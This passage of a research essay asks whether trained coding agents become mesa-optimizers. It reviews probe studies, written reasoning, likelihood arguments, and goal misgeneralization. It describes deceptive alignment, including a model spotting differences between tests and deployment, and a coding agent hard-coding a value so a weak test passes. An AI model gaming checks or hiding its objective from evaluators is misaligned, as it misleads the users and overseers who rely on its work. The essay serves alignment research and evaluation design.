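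This is more direct evidence of an inner learning procedure than behaviour can provide, but such a procedure can work without search, by adjusting stored values after each surprise rather than comparing possible futures. Demircan and colleagues also point out that the signals arose in a model trained to predict text. Anyone who found them in a coding agent would have to examine the model from before its agentic training to know whether reinforcement learning had produced them.

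Later studies found related signals. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Qwen3-32B wrote a series of creative texts that each received a reward of 1 or 10. Many of its attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to use, attended more to the high-reward attempts, while others attended more to the low-reward ones. These attention patterns are only correlated with reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports small groups of neurons that encode expected reward and others that encode errors in predicting it. The paper's interventions link the expected-reward neurons to reward signals.

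### Inside a coding agent

At least one study has examined what a coding agent represents while it works on a repository. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open models on 1,231 tasks. After each edit, they checked whether the code parsed, whether it passed all the tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it failed any test it used to pass. They then trained linear probes to predict these properties from the model's activations.

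Silva and colleagues measured the probes' success by AUC, here the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct program higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.83 when predicting whether the code passed all the tests, and fell to 0.5 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Other probes predicted the program's state after further steps, and did better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues call this the agent's latent programming horizon and interpret it as a sign that the agent anticipates programs it has yet to write.

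A simpler explanation is that the activations reflect how hard the task is. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with 80% of programs correct, and half are hard, with 20% correct. A probe that recognises only whether the task is easy has an AUC of

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

where the second term counts ties as half. It could do this from the first step, and predict 25 steps ahead just as well. Silva and colleagues tested their probes on tasks that were absent from the probes' training data, but difficulty can be recognisable in new tasks too. In addition, the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program 25 steps later may sometimes be the same program.

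Comparing runs on the same task would remove the effect of difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does this and also checks its probes against a baseline that uses only how long the run has lasted.

A probe also cannot show whether the agent uses the information when it chooses its next command. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that agents' hidden states reliably indicate whether they need a tool, even when the agents fail to act on that need. A coding agent might similarly represent that its patch is wrong and submit it anyway.

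No one seems to have published an experiment that changes such a signal inside a coding agent partway through a repository task and checks whether the agent edits differently, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) applies activation patching to models that read code with conflicting cues, but not to an agent, and says that researchers have rarely used such methods in software engineering. It is therefore still unknown whether a coding agent compares possible code patches in its activations.

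### Search in written reasoning

Language-model agents can also search in text. Before editing anything, a coding agent might write that it could repair the renaming helper or add a special case to the loading function, that the special case would leave other callers broken, and that it will therefore repair the helper. A reader can see the two options, the predicted consequence and the choice without using a probe.

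A mesa-optimizer has to do its own searching. Whether the model does so here depends on whether "the model" means a single pass through the network or the agent's policy over a whole episode. A single pass produces one token, roughly a word or part of one, and need not contain the whole comparison of options. The policy, however, runs over many passes and uses the text as memory. If an agent can learn through its context, it would be odd to say that it can't search there.

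The scaffold can also do the searching. If a program samples ten patches from the model and submits the one that passes the most tests, the model only supplies the options. Prompting the model to list three fixes and compare them is an intermediate case, because a person chose the procedure but the model has to predict how each fix would work.

A written comparison also has to affect the choice. As template collapse showed, an agent's actions can fail to follow from its reasoning, and it might choose a patch first and then write a comparison that supports it.

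In some experiments, the written reasoning clearly affects the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that led to a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action the reasoning had originally led to, depending on how much of the reasoning it received. It gave only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action originally taken in response to the prompt.

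*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests this with agents that move files and have to keep track of which ones are locked. In one experiment, the locks change partway through. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly followed the outdated information. In 17 cases it moved the file that was now locked, and in 4 it moved the unlocked one. With its own written reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked one in 37. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for the opposite situation, it moved the locked file in 39 cases and the unlocked one in 4. The written reasoning helped the agent work out the current state, and the agent followed that reasoning even when it was wrong.

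But an agent can follow its reasoning without searching. The transplanted text may only restate the facts of the other situation, or contain a decision that the agent then carries out. In the mismatched pairs, the first tenth of the reasoning moved the average probability to about 0.6, and the next 80% added at most about 0.07. On average, then, the later text did little to change the preferred action, although the comparison may sometimes have come early.

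Other studies place the failure before the final action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents carry out the decisions they state but fail to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) finds that models often write an intermediate structure and then bypass it in their final answer. When the models had to pass the structure to a tool, the gap between structure and answer nearly disappeared across eight models and four datasets.

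A coding agent can make its comparison of candidate patches harder to bypass by applying each patch in turn and running the tests. This replaces predicted consequences with real test results, but the agent could still ignore them. To check whether it uses them, an experimenter could change the result for one patch, cut off the transcript before the agent states a conclusion, and see which patch it chooses. If the agent reliably switches to whichever patch now has the better result, the comparison is helping to determine its choice.

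## What does a routine, or its absence, show about mesa-optimization?

A coding agent could be a mesa-optimizer or not, whether it always reads, tests and patches in the same order or handles every bug differently. Hubinger and colleagues classify systems by their internal computation, and count one as an optimizer only if it searches for options that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Their counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does no searching itself, since the person who designed it did that.

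A trained model can involve two such searches. The training algorithm, or base optimizer, searches for weights that earn a high reward, which is the base objective. If the resulting model also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard by which it compares its options is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good results in training. An observer who knew everything the agent does could also infer a behavioral objective, the goal that its actions appear to serve. Every system has a behavioral objective, though for something like a bottle cap it is trivial.

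### Three claims in one

People who say that agentic training produces mesa-optimizers may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The agent adapts within an episode.
2. The agent has a general learning procedure.
3. The agent searches for actions that serve an internal objective.

Only the third is mesa-optimization, and the other two don't imply it. A bandit player that keeps counts of wins and losses adapts without comparing plans. Conversely, a car's route planner searches for the fastest road but learns nothing from the journey.

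A participant in the 2020 discussion gave an example that separates the first two claims. Dactyl is a robot hand that turns a cube. Its developers used the PPO algorithm to train a network that adapts to many possible hands on the fly. The participant guessed that the network does this several orders of magnitude faster than PPO could retrain it. This inner procedure is fast because it is narrow. It would be useless for learning a video game, whereas PPO can learn both tasks.

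Each claim therefore needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts within an episode | The search or the patch changes when an experimenter changes a test result | Different commands for different bugs |
| Has a general learning procedure | The agent improves with examples of a structure that training did not contain | Improvement on a familiar kind of hidden fact |
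| Searches to serve an internal objective | Changing the predicted result of one option inside the model changes the choice, and one standard explains its choices in new situations | Good plans, or a probe that can predict future actions |

### How much should adaptation change our minds?

Shah objected that basic theory already predicted the bandit results, and the same objection applies to a single coding agent. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an agent searches internally, and we expect it to adapt with 95% probability if it searches internally and 90% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so seeing the agent adapt raises the probability that it searches internally only to about 21%.

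Watching more episodes hardly helps, because they all come from the same policy. Once we know that this agent follows up its test results, we should expect it to do so again whether or not it searches, so the next episode has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If we treated 100 adaptive episodes as independent evidence, we would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.90 a hundred times and wrongly end up 98% sure that the agent searches.

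A fixed routine is similarly weak evidence in the other direction, because an agent that compared several plans for every bug might conclude each time that it should run the tests first. If 70% of agents that search would follow the routine, and 80% of agents that don't, then seeing the routine lowers the probability of search from 20% to about 18%.

To find a ratio far from 1, we need an observation that agents without search would rarely produce. We could use a task where an agent that follows its habits would act differently from one that predicts consequences. Suppose a repository has an invented build tool. One part of its manual says that every test run starts by clearing a certain folder, and another part says that this folder contains the only log of the crash. An agent that normally runs the tests first, but here copies the log beforehand, seems to have predicted that the tests would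 delete it. If we expect this from half of the agents that search and from 10% of the others, which may just have a habit of making backups, the ratio is 5 and the probability of search rises from 20% to 56%. If the agent destroys the log, the probability falls to 12%.

An intervention inside the model could give still stronger evidence. Researchers might alter the activations that seem to encode the expected result of one candidate patch and find that the agent switches to another. If we expect this with probability 0.6 from an agent that searches and 0.05 from one that doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 12 and the probability that the agent searches rises to 75%. All these figures are guesses, but a ratio of 12 is so much larger than one of 1.06 that quite different guesses would still leave a large gap.

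### Why the model has to do it

Hubinger gave another reason to expect almost any successful agent to adapt. Reinforcement learning can update the weights only after the agent has acted and received a reward. In the missing-timeout case, the grade arrives after the agent has submitted its patch, too late for an update to help it identify the renaming helper as the cause. If a good patch depends on identifying the cause, the model has to do so while it runs.

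He also put the argument more generally. Suppose every reasonably efficient policy that does well on a task has to perform some operation f. ("Efficient" excludes a giant lookup table of precomputed answers.) Either the model performs f, or the training algorithm performs it and puts the result into the weights. But the training algorithm doesn't change the weights between an observation and the action that depends on it, so the model has to perform f.

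Another participant accepted this reasoning but doubted that f had to be learning. A task may require only a policy that responds to what it observes, and even a very sophisticated policy of this kind need not resemble a reinforcement learning algorithm. This participant also thought of learning as a lasting change, and an algorithm that updates the weights after every step could make the same change before the next step. Hubinger offered text prediction as a counterexample, since a model has to learn from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. The other participant agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense but said it may not require an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

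The timing argument supports the first of the three claims for any agent that does well on tasks with a hidden variable. Whether it supports the others depends on f. A short table is enough if f combines the traceback with how common each fault is. If f compares the consequences of plans that nobody has tried, the agent has to search, but someone still needs to show that coding tasks can't be solved without this comparison.

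A third participant argued that the memory may do this job better than the weights, even when both could do it, because the memory can move from one estimate to another in a single step. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the weights that suit one situation may be far from those that suit the next.

### Conditions that favour search

Since behaviour on ordinary tasks changes the probability so little, a lot depends on the starting estimate. Hubinger and colleagues discuss several features of training that might make a mesa-optimizer more likely, and they illustrate the effect of varied tasks with a small model. Training has a total amount P of optimization to spend. There are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The trained model does an amount x of its own optimization in each situation, and it costs f(x) to produce a model that can do this.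 Here f is a cost, not the operation in the timing argument. Training picks the x that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is the amount of direct tuning each situation gets, which shrinks as N grows because the situations share it. The second term isn't divided by N because the model can use its whole search on the situation it is in.

As an invented example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5 and each kind gets about 1,000 units of tuning, so the model runs almost entirely on trained habits. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50 and each kind gets 75 units. With 200 kinds, the best x is 100, and all of P goes into producing a model that searches.

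Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that every situation needs its own policy seems especially doubtful for software, where a few methods of investigation work on a great many bugs. Even tens of thousands of tasks could have a small N. Their other conditions also give a mixed picture for coding agents:

| Condition | Expected effect on mesa-optimization | In coding agents |
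|---|---|---|
| Pressure towards simple policies | Favours it, because a search procedure can be shorter than a list of answers | Present to some degree in all neural networks, but large models also have room for many habits |
| Memory between steps | Favours it, because the model can store intermediate results | The context, and sometimes notes files |
| Tasks that involve modelling people | Favours it, because people often optimize | Text written by people, user requests |
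| Penalty on computing time | Disfavours it | Length penalties in some training runs |
| Search supplied by programmers | Disfavours it, because the model gains less from its own | Scaffolds that sample several patches and pick one |

The length penalty that Golubev and colleagues used only partly matches the fourth condition. It counts steps, so it discourages an agent from trying one repair after another in the repository. It doesn't penalize computation before a step, and might even encourage the agent to compare repairs before it edits anything.

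The memory condition has more support now than it did in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues called a network that stores information across episodes completely hypothetical. Chen and colleagues now train models to write hints for later tasks, which is a similar way to store information, but in text.

Training also has to be able to reach a mesa-optimizer through small changes to the weights. Half of a search procedure may earn no reward, which would leave training with no signal to develop the other half. This may be less of an obstacle for a language model that can already write out two possible repairs and compare them. Hubinger said in 2020 that text prediction meets all the requirements for producing mesa-optimizers. If he is right, a coding agent could have been one before its agentic training began.

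### Searching and steering

The 2019 paper named the work of Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues as the existing research that seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers. But nobody had shown that their networks search, and in 2020 Demski proposed separate terms for two kinds of inner optimization. A model doing mesa-search compares options, while one doing mesa-control steers towards some outcome without comparing them, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating because the room is cold. A coding agent that keeps editing until the tests pass could be doing mesa-control.

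Demski thought the bandit networks were a significant counterargument to the idea that controllers are less dangerous because they don't plan around obstacles. An inner reinforcement learning procedure can adapt to new situations and produce novel, clever behaviour, so it deserves more concern than a thermostat even if it never searches. He also saw no reason why an inner learner should be more agentic in a reinforcement learning system than in one that predicts text.

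Demski agreed that the experiments provided little evidence, but thinking about them made him expect more inner alignment problems, in which a model's own objective differs from the one it was supposed to acquire in training. He had thought of mesa-optimization as a rare and abrupt event. He now saw a spectrum from good conditional models to general learners, with many training methods moving systems along it as they grow, and he saw no reason for the movement to stop. Shah replied that he didn't know how else one could think about it. Demski also saw some good news, since misaligned systems might appear while their abilities were still moderate, which would give researchers time to develop countermeasures.

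This is a reasonable argument for expecting more capable inner learners, but it needs a further premise to support expecting more misalignment. A system can get better at learning within an episode and still use what it learns to do what its training rewarded. The usual reason to doubt that it will is that many different objectives fit the same training data, and that applies to systems anywhere on the spectrum.

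### Is search the right thing to look for?

Matthew Barnett argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the definition leaves out some failures it should cover. In his example, a network plays a game where it earns rewards by opening chests with keys. Going to the nearest key earns rewards in training, so the network learns to do that. It can follow a wall until it sees a key and then walk towards it, which takes almost no search. If keys later become plentiful and chests scarce, the network will keep collecting keys it doesn't need. Barnett prefers the term "malign generalization" for cases where a system's behaviour in use is so bad that we would rather it had failed completely.

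He also thinks the definition excludes humans, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, because most human behaviour doesn't come from comparing options against an explicit objective. One reader objected that people do optimize explicitly some of the time, such as when trying to get out of debt, and that this may be all that matters for safety. The reader imagined three prisoners: Alice thinks only about escaping, Carol never plans an escape, and Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90% of the time, Carol's chance of slipping through all of them is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Bob's chance is much higher because he will look for a moment when all five fail together. A coding agent that follows a fixed routine for 19 steps out of 20 could likewise optimize explicitly in the twentieth.

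Whether an agent searches may also be a matter of degree. *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* quotes a comment pointing out that standard search algorithms may evaluate millions of candidates on a realistic problem, while a person evaluates perhaps a few dozen and otherwise relies on abstractions and analogies. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method for solving systems of equations, computes the answer without evaluating any candidates. An agent that considers two patches before choosing one is closer to the person than to a standard search algorithm.

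Another difficulty is that a system can reproduce a searcher's behaviour without obviously searching. Hubinger and colleagues had conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem, the one with the fewest logical components, can't be a mesa-optimizer. Demski expected such a circuit to come closer to memorizing the results of a search, but concluded that this would be just as worrying, since the circuit could follow the same policy as an agent that searches. Another participant replied that a circuit that simulates a searcher is itself searching.

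The amount of space needed to memorize answers helps to separate these cases. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, a table of answers needs 2³⁰ rows, about a billion. If a search can find each answer in 900 steps, a circuit that carries out those steps needs only thousands of components. A compact circuit will therefore probably do something like the search. But if the search takes about a billion steps, a circuit for it would be roughly as large as the table. A small model that behaves like a good planner across a huge range of situations is therefore more likely to be doing some planning than one that does so across only a few.

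Shah distinguished three worries, from general to specific. The first is that a model generalizes badly in some arbitrary way. The second is that it makes sense to describe the model as pursuing a goal, and this goal differs from the one in training. The third is that the model contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah held the second worry and thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away with the third. One of that paper's authors largely agreed. He considered the main claim to be that a system's own goals generally differ from its reward, and he was happy to drop the claim that the system is an optimizer. According to a footnote in the paper, search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent but unsafe objective.

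### A routine can pursue the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their abilities in a new environment but use them for the wrong goal. In the best-known experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers could see this failure from the agent's behavior, without finding a search process inside it.

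A coding routine could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the only visible test of the missing timeout loads an old settings file and checks that the timeout is 30. An agent could add a line to `load_config()` that sets the timeout to 30 whenever it is missing. The test passes, but a user whose old file specifies 60 now gets 30 and no error. An agent needs only the rule "edit the code until the failing test passes" to produce this patch.

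Training may not correct the rule even if hidden tests determine the reward. If the visible tests in the training repositories are thorough, patches that pass them might also pass the hidden tests 98% of the time. Always fixing the underlying fault would then increase the average reward by only 0.02 per task. Under the length penalty of Golubev and colleagues, each step after the tenth reduces the reward by 0.033, so if finding the real fault takes one such step, training would favour the shortcut of stopping once the visible tests pass. In a project with few tests, an agent that learned this shortcut might be wrong 40% of the time.

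If the visible tests also determine the reward, the agent is doing what its developers rewarded, and the mistake is in the reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and treats it, along with goal misgeneralization, as one of two general ways that reward maximization could produce misaligned agents. Both can happen in the same system, and neither requires inner search.

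*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats mesa-optimization as a separate route to a wrong goal because a learned optimizer may deliberately conceal its objective. The coin agent did not conceal its objective, and moving the coin once exposed it. In the extreme case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a model works towards the training objective only to protect its own. Such a model would have to represent the training process and predict the consequences of misbehaving. Search therefore matters much more for deceptive alignment than for shortcuts past a weak test.

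Demski later came to think the boundary needn't be settled first. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he proposes including everything from search down to lookup tables. He argues that realistic strategies without search still compress what they learned, so they can generalize, including in the wrong direction. Barnett's follow-up, *malign generalization without internal search*, describes an agent that switches between learned habits. If the landing pad in a spacecraft game is always red during training, the agent may learn to steer relative to red ground, and could then land skilfully in the wrong place.

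The evidence for such failures is mostly about behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that the examples up to then conclusively showed only behavioural goal misgeneralization, in which a system acts as if it had the wrong goal. The review notes that in realistic settings a wrong goal can look like incompetence. For example, a medical system that learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignant tumours would make bad predictions on more varied pictures. A developer who found the hard-coded timeout might similarly take it for poor debugging.

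*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference between a wrong goal and incompetence matters. Better predictions help an agent that plans badly because it mispredicts the results of its actions, but they make an agent that predicts well and values the wrong results more effective at pursuing them. An agent that aims only to satisfy visible tests would get better at finding shortcuts as it learned to predict what those tests check.

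### What changes for someone who deploys an agent

Testers can cover a simple routine fairly well. If an agent's next step depends only on which of four places the traceback ends in and whether its last edit passed, there are eight cases to try. An agent that compares plans is harder to cover, because an option that never came up during testing can change its choice. Statistical guarantees have the same weakness, because they hold only if later runs resemble the tests. Under that assumption, after 3,000 test runs without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million runs. But a deceptive agent would look for ways to tell later runs from tests. Hubinger and colleagues list some differences it might notice, including that its actions have real consequences and that the developers can't correct it.

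*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests narrower training as one precaution, because varied tasks favour search. This has a drawback for coding agents, since varied projects are also what rewards them for working out unfamiliar conventions.

An agent's abilities can also grow during a long episode. The paper counts running a system for longer, or giving it more memories, as a change from the training conditions. It describes a model that behaves well only until it has run long enough to find a more complicated strategy. The growth in ability doesn't depend on search. The smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained did much better on the fourth task in an environment than on the first, so an evaluator who tested only first tasks would have badly underestimated it. A sensible evaluation of a coding agent that keeps notes would include the late stages of long projects, with the accumulated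 notes in place, and would check for access or skills that the agent didn't have at the start.

Finally, how developers can detect a wrong objective depends on what form it takes. If the model contains an explicit mesa-objective, interpretability researchers might be able to find it and compare it with the intended one. Barnett warns that this will be much harder if the network has no clean objective, and a routine like "edit until the test passes" may exist only as a pattern of responses. Behavioural tests can still expose that routine if they separate the two goals that coincided during training, as moving the coin did. In the timeout case, a tester could add an old settings file with a value of 60, leave the visible test unchanged and see which value the repaired program loads.
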